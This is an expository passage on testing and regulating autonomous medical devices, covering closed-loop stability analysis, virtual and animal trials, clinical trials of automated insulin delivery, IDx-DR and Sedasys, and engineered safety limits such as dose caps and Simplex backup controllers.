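Engineers use mathematical analysis mainly to check whether the loop is stable. A controller that acts on old information can overcorrect. It keeps raising the dose while the last increase is still taking effect, then cuts it too far when the pressure overshoots. If each swing is larger than the last, the loop is unstable. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) describes a ventilator controller, tested on dogs in 1978, that oscillated because of a problem with its blood-acidity sensor.

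Two margins measure how far a loop is from instability. The gain margin is how many times stronger than modelled the patient's response could be before the swings stopped dying out. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could tolerate. With a gain margin of 3, the controller should remain stable in patients up to three times as sensitive as the model, so one calculation covers a range of untested patients. But these margins apply to linear systems, in which doubling the dose doubles the effect, whereas blood-pressure drugs lose effect at high doses and a pump can't take a drug back out of the patient. The FDA therefore wants makers to explain how such simplifications limit the analysis, and how fallback modes and other safety features make up for them.

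Entirely virtual testing simulates the patient, sensor, algorithm and pump. It is fast and can include extreme patients and broken components, but it doesn't test the physical device.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real device treats a simulated patient. For the blood-pressure controller, an instrument measures how much drug the pump delivers and passes the figure to the patient model, which calculates the new pressure. A signal generator feeds that pressure to the controller as if it came from an artery. This can reveal a sluggish pump or a late message. The test runs in real time, so an hour of treatment takes an hour to test. The test equipment can add its own delays, so the FDA recommends measuring its speed and accuracy.

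### A virtual trial step by step

The maker starts with equations for the patient. Chalumuri, Arabidarrehdor and colleagues (2024), in *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response*, built a fairly small model for testing devices that give fluids to bleeding patients. Its inputs are the rates of bleeding and infusion. From these it calculates blood volume, heart rate and the volume of blood the heart pumps per beat, and then

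blood pressure = heart rate × volume per beat × resistance of the blood vessels

Feedback terms pull some of these quantities back towards a normal level, as reflexes do in the body. The model has 25 parameters, including the starting values and the strength of each feedback.

Different parameter values describe different patients. Chalumuri and colleagues fitted a set of values to each of 27 experiments on sheep and used the results to generate further virtual subjects. A maker has to choose the values together, because no real patient has an adult's weight and a small child's blood volume.

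Patients also change during treatment, so the maker alters some parameters while the simulation runs, for instance by making the blood vessels gradually less responsive to the drug. The maker then adds disturbances, such as sudden bleeding or a second drug, and device faults, such as a noisy sensor or a blocked pump.

Finally, the maker runs thousands of cases and looks for what the failures have in common. Suppose 60 of 10,000 runs fail, and 55 of those involve patients with low drug sensitivity who start to bleed when the pump is already near its maximum rate. The maker can redesign the controller, add an earlier warning, or exclude such patients from the operating envelope, the stated set of patients and conditions for which the device may act automatically.

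A virtual trial can uncover some unspecified behaviour in this way. The trial has to include low sensitivity, bleeding and a nearly saturated pump, but nobody has to foresee that they are dangerous together. A trial that finds no failures is weaker evidence. By the zero-failure bound, 10,000 runs without a failure would put the failure rate at no more than about 1 in 3,300, but only among virtual patients in the proportions the maker chose.

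### The diabetes simulator

The best-known virtual patients have type 1 diabetes, in which the body produces too little insulin. Researchers at the Universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator that combines equations for how people absorb meals and respond to insulin with models of the errors in glucose sensors and insulin pumps. It has 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, reports that it simulates a day of automatic treatment in under two seconds.

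In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator of diabetes patients as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical studies of closed-loop insulin control, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. Developers still had to test their devices on people. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in the body. It recommends simulation for testing extreme situations and stability, and for ruling out poor designs.

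People's sensitivity to insulin varies over the day, and many people with diabetes have a rise in glucose in the early morning, known as the dawn phenomenon. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator left out both effects, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. A controller that handled mornings badly could have passed on all 300 virtual patients, and adding more patients of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

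Doctors already knew about the dawn phenomenon when earlier versions of the model left it out. Every model omits most of what happens in a body, and its builders have to guess which omissions will matter. The 2017 version added the daily rhythm, but older versions stayed in use. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* (2022) used a commercial version without it and acknowledged that this could limit the significance of simulations with several meals.

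### When to believe a model

The FDA refers device makers to V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for assessing whether a computer model of a medical device is credible enough to rely on. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019), a review by FDA staff, explains how the standard applies to virtual patients.

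The maker first states the model's context of use, meaning the exact question the model will help to answer. The greater the risk of a wrong answer, the more evidence the model needs. A model that helps an engineer compare early designs needs less evidence than one that determines which patients may receive the device. The maker then verifies and validates the model, terms that have different meanings when applied to a device. Verification checks that the computer solves the equations correctly. Validation checks that they are the right equations by comparing the model's predictions with real measurements. The FDA wants those measurements to come from data that was not used to build the model.

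Published work often fell short of this. Parvinian and colleagues found that researchers regularly cited a model's good fit to the data used to tune it as evidence that the model was credible. Several groups had also adjusted the parameters of an existing model of how patients respond to a drug that lowers blood pressure, so that it would represent unusually sensitive or resistant patients. They rarely provided evidence that the altered model still responded like a real patient. This evidence is important because representing unusual patients is a main reason makers use simulation.

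Chalumuri and colleagues did better by repeatedly building a virtual population from all but one of the sheep datasets and checking whether any member resembled the one left out. They then repeated the check with 12 pigs that had bled and received fluid on a different schedule. The closest virtual animal differed from the real one by less than 13% on average for the sheep and 12% for the pigs. This shows that the population contained something like each real animal, but not that it contained the right proportion of each kind. A maker would also have to justify applying a model based on sheep to people. The model has no input for drugs that tighten the blood vessels, so its credibility for fluid devices does not extend to the blood-pressure controller.

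The FDA adds that the model used to evaluate a controller will generally differ from the one used to design it, and will often be more detailed. This is sensible, because a controller tuned on a set of equations will probably do well on them even if they are wrong.

### A blood-pressure controller on three platforms

Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, tested a controller in simulation, on a bench rig and in two pigs. It sets the infusion rate from the error, the gap between the target and the measured pressure:

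infusion rate = Kp × error + Ki × accumulated error + Kd × rate of change of error

The accumulated error raises the dose for a patient who responds weakly, and the last term slows the correction as the pressure nears the target. Engineers tune the controller by choosing the three constants.

| What stood in for the patient | Amount of testing | Within 5 mm of mercury of the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
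| Equations | 10,000 runs | 95% of runs after 294 simulated seconds |
| A bag of saline | 45 trials | 91% of the time, once first reached |
| A pig given clevidipine to lower its pressure | One animal, several trials | 94% of the time, once first reached |
| A pig given noradrenaline to raise its pressure | One animal, several trials | 57% of the time, once first reached |

The 10,000 simulations took 23 minutes. They used five starting pressures with random noise added, so they are closer to testing five patients 2,000 times each than to testing 10,000 different patients. A second set of 10,000 added sudden rises and falls of 20 millimetres of mercury, and the controller recovered from these in less than 30 simulated seconds.

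In the bench tests, a pump changed the pressure in the bag by adding or withdrawing fluid. The pressure settled at the target in every trial. The average overshoot was less than 4 millimetres, but the worst was 27, far above the limit of 10 that a manufacturer might set. The bag responds immediately, whereas a drug takes time to act, so the rig mainly tested whether the monitor, software and pump worked together.

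Both pigs were already undergoing operations for surgical training. The one given noradrenaline lost its spleen, both kidneys and part of its liver during the session, and its blood pressure never settled at the target. Sriram and colleagues suggest that cold, bleeding and the open abdomen may explain this, and note that blood transfusion is a better treatment for such bleeding. The simulated patients could not grow colder and respond less and less to drugs, but the researchers say a later version of the computer model could include this.

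The researchers also changed the constants between platforms and between pig trials, so the simulations did not test the settings used in the pigs. The 57% isn't necessarily poor, since Sriram and colleagues cite a trial of blood-pressure drugs for shock in which more than two-thirds of hourly readings fell outside the target range. Nobody adjusted the infusion by hand in the same pig, so the study can't show whether a person would have done better.

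### Three pigs on automatic life support

Several controllers running on one patient may interact. In *Fully automated life support* (2018), Klingert, Peter and colleagues kept three healthy pigs under anaesthesia for 72 hours each while five automatic systems managed their fluids, breathing rate, blood sugar, calcium and acidity. Staff turned the animals, cleared their airways and took blood samples, but nobody adjusted the treatments the systems controlled.

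Blood sugar and exhaled carbon dioxide were each within the normal range in 98% of measurements, acidity in 89% and calcium in 73%. The researchers took blood samples only every two hours, which delayed the response to some abnormal values. Autopsies showed no visible harm.

The fluid system decided whether a pig needed fluid by briefly raising the pressure in the pig's lungs and measuring how much its blood pressure changed. The change was much larger when a pig lay on its back, so the system gave more fluid in that position, while pigs on their sides mostly needed none. A simulation could easily have missed this effect, because it would have appeared only if somebody had thought to model the pig's posture.

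The study covers 216 hours of treatment but only three animals. Three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% among similar pigs. Klingert and colleagues warn that the system might perform much worse in critically ill animals or people. The researchers also left out drugs that raise blood pressure and kept the anaesthetic dose fixed.

Such small numbers are normal. In the studies of automatic carbon dioxide control that von Platen and colleagues list, the animal experiments used between 1 and 30 animals, and even 30 successes without a failure would leave an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate. Avital, Snider and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, note that a controller designed on human data may perform worse in an animal, so failures can also be hard to interpret. Tests on healthy volunteers avoid this species difference,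 but ethics limits how much stress researchers may put on them.

The FDA recommends animal studies for questions that analysis, bench tests and clinical studies cannot answer. A test on one pig can reveal an interaction between a drug, a sensor and a living circulation that was missing from the model, but showing how often it happens takes far more animals.

### Robots that operate on tissue

Surgical robots are harder to simulate because soft tissue stretches, tears and varies between animals. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learned part of a gallbladder removal by imitating recorded demonstrations. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in its test, none of which were used in training. A higher-level model chooses the next step or a correction and expresses it in words, such as an instruction to move the left gripper, and a lower-level model turns the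 words into movement.

The test covered clipping the duct and artery and cutting between the clips, which the team divides into 17 tasks. It did not include freeing the gallbladder from the liver. The organs came from dead animals, so there was no bleeding or movement from breathing. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary, adds that people loaded the clips and changed the tools, and that the robot was about 41% slower than the one surgeon the team compared it with.

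Eight successes out of eight give a zero-failure bound of 31%. Counting tasks instead of gallbladders does not lower it. The robot completed 8 × 17 = 136 tasks, which limits the failure rate to about 2% per task if the tasks are independent, but over the 17 tasks in an operation that gives the same 31%. To lower the bound to 1 in 100, the team would need 299 gallbladders without a failure. The bound would also apply only to similar organs, whereas people who have this operation often have gallstones or inflammation.

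The robot noticed and corrected small mistakes, such as a missed grasp. This matters more than a perfect first attempt, but it depended partly on the training data. In an interview for Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, said the team had to predict how the robot might go wrong and include those mistakes in the data. There is some evidence that the robot can also handle conditions it was not trained on. The *SRT-H* (2025) project page shows it still performing well when the team used red dye to imitate blood. Krieger said the next step was live pigs.

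Another team has since tested a robot controlled by learned software in live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared 31 designs for removing a rabbit's appendix, running each 16 times in a simulator. A common shortcut is to measure how closely the software's predicted movements match a surgeon's recorded ones. In one series of designs, the match improved steadily while the share of runs with a dangerous movement at the entry point into the body rose from 6% to 69%. A test on recordings can miss this because the software's movements don't affect its next input, whereas in a closed loop they do.

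The simulator's predictions were only partly right. The chosen design made dangerous movements in 19% of simulated runs but in none of the later sessions on a dead rabbit. The simulator correctly predicted problems with the component that recognises the stage of the operation. In live rabbits, this component agreed with the surgeon only 25% of the time, and the surgeon had to select the stage by hand.

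With that help, the robot completed the operation in three of four live rabbits. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one arm as the surgeon handed over control, before the software had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. The 31 simulated comparisons had not included this handover. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 75%.

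## Clinical trials of devices that act on their own

A trial in patients includes whatever the mathematical models and animal tests left out. However, its main result is an average, and it applies to one version of the device, used in patients the researchers selected, by users they trained and stayed in contact with. Each of these limits can hide device behaviour that nobody listed in advance.

Suppose researchers give the blood-pressure controller to 100 patients. In 98 of them it raises the time on target by 20 percentage points, and in the other two it oscillates and lowers it by 40. The average gain is still 18.8 points. If the researchers had excluded patients like those two, the average gain would have been 20 points and they would have missed the problem. If attentive nurses had switched the controller off at the first swing, the two patients might have come to no harm, but hospitals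 that bought it later would not have known how much its safety depended on those nurses. An update could also make the controller oscillate in different patients.

### Automated insulin delivery

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) led a six-month randomised trial of a closed-loop system, which adjusts insulin automatically, at seven American university centres. It included 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71. The researchers assigned 112 to the closed-loop system and 56 to a glucose sensor and an insulin pump without closed-loop control. Average time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with the closed-loop system and was 59% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day.

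These patients had more help than most users will get. Staff trained them, saw them four times, telephoned them five times and reviewed their device data at every contact. The closed-loop group also made 28 unscheduled visits because of device problems. In 86% of cases, the patient, or the parent of a minor, had at least a bachelor's degree. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how someone with less support would cope when the system behaved unexpectedly.

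The trial uncovered one unspecified behaviour. In March 2019, a software error forced the patients still in the closed-loop group to stop using the automatic mode. In certain circumstances, the error stopped insulin delivery for up to several hours, or caused an unwanted dose when delivery restarted. Nobody came to serious harm. The 33 affected patients went without the automatic mode for up to four weeks, until they received a corrected version over the web.

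The last patients had joined in October 2018, so no patient had more than about six weeks left in the trial. The published average therefore mostly reflects the version with the error. A repair of this kind probably has little effect on time in range, but it could introduce a new, rare fault, and little time remained in the trial to detect one.

The main safety worry with automatic insulin is severe hypoglycaemia, blood sugar so low that the patient becomes confused or unconscious and needs someone else's help. Brown and colleagues recorded none in either group. But the 112 people in the closed-loop group each used the device for half a year, a total of only 56 years of use. If the true rate were 2 events per 100 years of use, the chance of seeing none in that group would be about 33%. At twice that rate, the chance would still be 11%. The researchers had calculated that 123 patients were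 enough to show an effect on time in range, and raised the number to 168 to assess safety better. This added only about 15 years of use to the closed-loop group.

Newer trials are not much more informative about rare events. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025) studied 319 adults for 13 weeks, two-thirds of whom used an automatic system. Glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, fell by 0.9 percentage points with the device and by 0.3 without it. One person using the device had severe hypoglycaemia. The trial had almost twice as many patients as the 2019 one but ran for half as long, so the total time on the device was about the same.

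*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a six-month trial at 32 centres, in which 129 people used the device. Their rate of severe hypoglycaemia was 1.82 per 100 patient-years. This estimate is imprecise, because a single event in a trial of this size would give roughly the same rate.

| Trial | Total use of the device | Severe hypoglycaemia | Highest rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
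| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brown and colleagues | 56 years | 0 | 5.3 per 100 years |
| Kudva and colleagues | about 53 years | 1 | 8.9 per 100 years |
| *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* | about 55 years | about 1 | 8.6 per 100 years |

The 2025 trial also shows how participant selection removes situations in which a device might behave in ways its makers did not expect. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the exclusions included pregnant women and people taking corticosteroids, sulfonylureas or hydroxyurea. Corticosteroids can raise blood sugar sharply, sulfonylureas lower it independently of the pump, and hydroxyurea can make some glucose sensors read too high. The exclusions are sensible, but some people who use the device later will start taking one of these drugs. A commentary on the trial, summarised in the American College of Physicians'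 *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025), noted that the technology requires users to be attentive and to solve problems.

Pooling several trials helps, but can still leave the effect on severe hypoglycaemia uncertain. Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, combined 11 trials with 901 young patients and found a clear benefit of 11.5 percentage points more time in range. The risk of severe hypoglycaemia was 1.7 times as high with automation as without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 4.6, so automation might have reduced the risk by about a third or more than quadrupled it. *Efficacy and safety of hybrid closed-loop systems in children*, a meta-analysis limited to children under seven, has an even wider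 interval for this risk, from 0.22 to 10.51.

Steiman de Visser and colleagues also counted eight cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body has too little insulin. Seven were in the automated groups and one was in the comparison groups. They report a rate ratio of 2.24, with an interval of 1.13 to 4.42, but conclude that automation did not increase adverse events. The excess may be chance, because the interval looks far too narrow for eight cases and more patients had the device than did not. It still deserves follow-up, because no single trial had enough cases to reveal it.

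The review *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that researchers attributed the ketoacidosis in such trials to failed infusion sets (the tubing that carries insulin under the skin) or to people not using the device as instructed, rather than to the algorithm. This is useful to the engineers who write the algorithm, but it does not show whether the whole device is safe. A pump that keeps raising the dose through a blocked tube depends on the patient to notice, so these may be cases where the patient should have taken over but did not.

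### IDx-DR and the advantages of a narrow task

A trial can establish much more when the device has one job and a limited set of outputs. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR, the eye test described earlier, on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. For each person, the software could report that it had detected more than mild retinopathy, that it had not, or that the photographs were too poor to judge. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of the retina, and three experienced readers at a reading centre graded those photographs without knowing the software's result.

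The researchers fixed the endpoints in advance. An outside contractor locked the software and held the results, and the company had no access to either until the study was over. Each patient counted once, which meets the statistical requirement for independent trials much better than counting hours of treatment does.

Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had the disease, and the software detected it in 173 of them. Its estimated sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flagged, was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%). Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it cleared, was 90.7%. Both figures exceeded their goals, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The formal statistical test was easier to pass because it only required ruling out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. Given the confidence interval,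 the true sensitivity could be a little under 85%.

The software had a sensitivity of about 87% in clinics, whereas an almost identical version had reached 97% in an earlier laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to their stricter reference pictures and partly to the photographers, who were ordinary clinic staff with four hours of training. If the maker had relied on an archive of good photographs, it would have claimed that the software missed 3% of cases instead of about 13%.

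Patients whose eyes were difficult to examine were more likely to be left out of the main result. Among the 73 who finished the procedures but whose results the researchers could not analyse, 48% had a cloudy lens or one that could not be graded, compared with 10% of the others. The software had rejected the photographs of 33 of these patients, 10 of whom had the disease. The other 40 had no complete grading from the reading centre. The researchers recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about all 40, which is a good way to treat missing data when the question is safety. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%.

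A narrow endpoint also leaves out other eye diseases. The software was designed to detect diabetic eye disease, so it did not flag six people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. These were not failures of the software, but a specialist looking at the same retinas might have noticed the signs. The patients may reasonably have thought that their eyes were healthy.

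Later makers have repeated the design. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a new study of a successor to IDx-DR that uses a cheaper handheld camera, conducted at eight primary care sites with endpoints registered in advance. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three such studies of a competing product, with more than 1,200 patients in all. A device that holds conversations is much harder to test this way, because two quite different replies may both be acceptable and no reading centre can grade replies the device did not give. The FDA cleared UpDoc without a clinical study.

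### Sedasys

Sedasys, made by Ethicon Endo-Surgery, gave the drug propofol to people having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, an examination of the gullet and stomach. Propofol works and wears off quickly, but too much can stop a patient's breathing, so anaesthesia professionals usually give it. Ethicon wanted a gastroenterologist and a nurse to be able to give it with the machine's help. The machine calculated the first dose, monitored the patient, and reduced or stopped the infusion when breathing or oxygen fell.

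Ethicon removed the anaesthesiologist from its trials in stages, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013). An anaesthesiologist operated the device for the first 48 patients. A doctor and nurse operated it for the next 48, with an anaesthesiologist present. In the main trial, doctors and nurses used it without an anaesthesiologist.

In 2007, that trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight sites to Sedasys or the usual sedatives. The main measure combined how far, how long and how often blood oxygen fell below 90%. With Sedasys, the score was 82% lower among colonoscopy patients and 36% lower among upper endoscopy patients, though the second difference could easily be due to chance. Two sites had far more oxygen loss than the rest in both groups, so the overall average depended heavily on which sites took part. Nobody in the Sedasys group had a serious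 adverse event, which puts the rate of such events at no more than about 0.6% in similar patients.

The FDA was more worried that 12 of 496 Sedasys patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, against 5 of 504 (1.0%) in the other group. On a simple test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. But a patient who does not respond to a painful squeeze may soon need help with breathing, and the device was meant for teams without training in general anaesthesia. One of the 96 patients in the earlier studies had also been unresponsive, for two minutes, but a single case could not show whether this was a pattern.

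The trial measured the device and the clinician together. In 77% of colonoscopies, a clinician pressed a button for at least one extra dose, and these doses supplied 27% of the propofol. The device allowed extra doses even when the patient was short of oxygen or not responding, provided 90 seconds had passed since the last one. When a patient became too deeply sedated, the algorithm, the clinician or both might have been responsible.

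Advisers to the FDA voted 8 to 2 in 2009 for approval of Ethicon's SEDASYS sedation device with conditions. Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* reports that the agency nevertheless rejected the application in 2010. The FDA objected that Ethicon proposed to manage over-sedation by training users but had no clinical study showing that the training improved outcomes. In the terms of the FDA's later guidance on closed-loop devices, Ethicon had not shown that user intervention was an adequate risk control.

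The FDA approved Sedasys in 2013 for healthy adults and those with mild illness, on condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. One team member also had to be assigned only to monitor the patient. Ethicon agreed to two further studies, which might have allowed the FDA to drop the requirement for an anaesthesia professional nearby.

Ethicon launched the machine in October 2014, and it had failed commercially by March 2016, according to *Case study* by the US government's NCSES. The company said it wanted to invest elsewhere and denied that safety had influenced the decision. AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys* (2024) points to low interest, restructuring at the parent company Johnson & Johnson, and insurance payments that did not cover the machine's supplies. The restrictions probably contributed, since the device was meant to save the cost of an anaesthesia professional.

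One Seattle hospital used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures, about 16 times as many as in the trial. The hospital's head of gastroenterology reported greater efficiency and patient satisfaction to AORN. A count of over-sedated patients would have been more useful for deciding whether the FDA's restriction was necessary.

### The size of trial that rare outcomes need

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a Swedish trial far larger than any of these in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read the images and helped them find suspicious areas.

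The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (roughly 82 cancers) and 1.76 without it (roughly 93). The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

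The trial was a non-inferiority trial, so it aimed to show only that AI support was not worse than the usual method by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. The upper limit of 18% was just within this margin. Such a result is useful when the new method has another advantage, and here AI support reduced the radiologists' workload. It also increased the share of cancers found at screening, from 73.8% to 80.5%.

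At least one radiologist read every examination in the trial, so it is good evidence for radiologists working with AI, but it can't show how many cancers the software would miss on its own. A hospital that wanted to stop having radiologists read the low-risk images would need another trial, probably of similar size.

### Trial designs for changing and open-ended devices

In its guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA does not prescribe a design for clinical studies and invites makers to discuss theirs with the agency. Researchers can choose from several designs when a device may change or when they cannot list its outputs.

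In silent running, the device receives real patients' data and makes decisions, but nobody acts on them. Researchers later compare the decisions with what clinicians did or with a reference diagnosis. The IDx-DR study was close to this, since neither the clinic staff nor the company saw the software's results. Silent running can include patients whom a trial would exclude for their own safety, and it produces many cases cheaply, so it is a good way to look for unlisted inputs. For example, a hospital could learn that the blood-pressure controller would have given an extreme dose whenever a nurse flushed the line to the pressure sensor.

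Silent running, in which the device's decisions are not carried out, works less well when those decisions would affect what happens next. As in a test on recordings, the controller's mistakes never accumulate. An insulin adviser's conversations can't be tested this way at all, because what the patient says next depends on what the device has just said. Silent running also can't test human supervision, because the device takes no actions to supervise.

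Staged release lets the device do more as evidence comes in, as Ethicon did with Sedasys. For the blood-pressure controller, a nurse might approve every dose for the first 50 patients, watch from the bedside for the next 300, and then turn to other work. Any unexpected behaviour will probably first occur while somebody is ready to stop the controller. Utah uses such stages in its pilots of AI prescribing. The rules for moving to the next stage should depend on how severe the harm could be, because 50 patients without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 6%. Testing with a nurse at the bedside also cannot show what will happen when she leaves, so somebody other than the nurse needs to observe the first patients of each new stage closely.

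Cluster randomisation assigns whole wards or clinics, instead of individual patients, to use the device or not. It is the best of these designs for studying supervisors, because a nurse's complacency about one patient's controller also affects how she adjusts another patient's infusion by hand. It can also capture changes across a ward, which may reduce its staffing once every bed has a controller. However, patients on the same ward resemble each other, so a cluster trial provides less statistical information than a trial that assigns the same number of patients individually. If 5% of the variation in outcomes lies between wards, 2,000 patients on 20 wards provide about as much information as 336 patients assigned individually. Cluster trials therefore need many wards and are an expensive way to look for rare harms.

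An adaptive trial changes as it runs, under rules the researchers write beforehand. They might drop the worse of two alarm settings halfway through, or stop early if patients come to harm. Without such rules, repeatedly checking the data as they come in makes false positives more likely. If there is no real difference, testing for one five times at the usual 5% level gives about a 14% chance of finding one.

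For devices that change, the most useful kind of adaptive trial keeps a comparison group running while new versions replace old ones. Researchers can then compare each version's results with the comparison group's results from the same months, instead of averaging over all versions as Brown and colleagues did. This design doesn't add evidence about rare events. If 1,500 patients use one version without a failure, the zero-failure bound is 0.2%. If those patients are split evenly among five versions, the bound is 1% for each, unless the maker can justify carrying evidence over from one version to the next.

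### The comparison with drugs

Defenders of autonomous devices can object that this standard is unfair, because regulators approve drugs without knowing their rare harms. A drug that 3,000 people have taken without liver failure could still cause it in 1 person in 1,000. Reports collected after doctors start prescribing the drug can reveal such harms, and the regulator then adds a warning or withdraws the drug.

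The objection is correct about the standard, since American law requires only reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Requiring data from a million patients before approval would have delayed access to automated insulin delivery for people whose glucose it kept in the target range for more than two extra hours a day.

But autonomous devices lack some of the features that make the approach tolerable for drugs. A drug in its tenth year on the market is still the molecule that researchers tested, so reports about it accumulate. A device's software changes, and each change makes earlier reports less relevant. A drug's rare harm usually appears in one patient at a time, while a faulty update can reach every user overnight. A doctor normally chooses a drug's dose and can change it if the patient reacts badly, but an autonomous device takes over part of that job.

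Devices also have advantages over drugs. They can record every dose and reading, so investigators don't have to rely on doctors remembering to file reports. Makers can also repair devices remotely, as happened within weeks during the 2019 insulin trial. The analogy with drug trials therefore suits the eye test fairly well, provided its software doesn't change while clinics collect results, but it suits a generative device badly if the underlying model changes every few months.

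## Limits built into the device

Simulations and trials will always miss some of what a device can do. Engineers therefore also restrict the device to limit the harm from behaviour nobody foresaw. If the pump in a blood-pressure controller cannot deliver more than 30 micrograms of noradrenaline a minute, engineers know that no software fault can cause a higher dose, even if they haven't predicted the fault.

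### Limits on dose and rate

The FDA's closed-loop guidance suggests several kinds of limit. Some are upper or lower bounds. For example, a machine that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the proportion in ordinary air. Other limits cap the total dose over time, counting any drug the body has not yet responded to, or restrict how fast the dose may change. The figures often come from the drug's labelling.

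Suppose the controller is giving 8 micrograms a minute when a fault makes the pressure reading drop sharply. Without a limit on the rate of change, the dose could jump at once to the maximum of 30. If it can rise by only 2 micrograms each minute, it takes 11 minutes to reach the maximum, and a nurse has time to respond to an alarm. But a patient whose pressure really has collapsed also waits 11 minutes for the full dose. The same limit applies in both cases, so the maker has to weigh one harm against the other when setting it.

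### Operating envelopes and unfamiliar inputs

Software can enforce part of a device's operating envelope (the patients and conditions it may treat automatically) by refusing to start without the information its entrance criteria require. Other parts depend on people. For example, UpDoc, the conversational insulin adviser, is not for people with type 1 diabetes, but that restriction is only as reliable as the clinician's diagnosis.

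Restricting a device to a narrow range of conditions reduces the number of situations the maker has to test. The restriction works only if somebody notices when a patient falls outside that range, for example by starting a drug that the trials excluded.

The device can also check for inputs unlike those it was built for. Some checks are simple, such as rejecting a blurred photograph or a pressure that no living person could have. For a learned function, engineers can measure how far a new input lies from the training data. This is less dependable, because it may flag a harmless change of camera and miss a rare disease. Rejecting an input protects the patient only if someone follows up, since some of the people whose photographs the eye test rejected did have the disease.

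A closed-loop device can instead compare its predictions with actual results. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes such a check in an experimental insulin system for type 1 diabetes. The software predicts how the patient's glucose should respond to the insulin delivered. If glucose falls at least 30 milligrams per decilitre an hour faster than predicted, the system stops the insulin. If the mismatch lasts more than two hours, the system alerts the patient and switches to manual dosing.

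This check doesn't need a list of causes. It would respond to exercise, which uses up glucose without insulin, and to a pump needle that has entered a vein. During 90 days of use by one person, it found a mismatch 9% of the time, but never for longer than 65 minutes. The researchers reviewed one week with him and found that exercise explained all five episodes of half an hour or more. Pausing the insulin was reasonable in those cases. A check that needed a nurse's attention 9% of the time would be much harder to tolerate.

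### A simple controller behind a complex one

Limits on single doses use only part of what engineers know about safe treatment. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed, goes further by adding a second controller. A complex controller, such as a neural network that predicts meals, normally runs the device. If a runtime monitor detects signs that the patient is about to leave the safe range, it switches control to a simple backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, while the complex controller may remain unverified. This makes the design attractive for learned functions, because the safety argument does not depend on how the neural network behaves.

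The monitor has to switch to the backup while it can still rescue the patient. Engineers call the set of states where this rescue is possible the recoverable region. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the way engineers describe this region constrains the whole switching rule. If they make the region too large, the monitor acts too late, and if they make it too small, the monitor keeps interrupting a controller that was working well.

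In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to return control to the neural network, and to retrain the network after it outputs an unsafe command. One of the paper's examples is an automatic insulin controller. Retraining might well improve the controller, but it would also change the device while a patient is using it, which would weaken the evidence from earlier trials.

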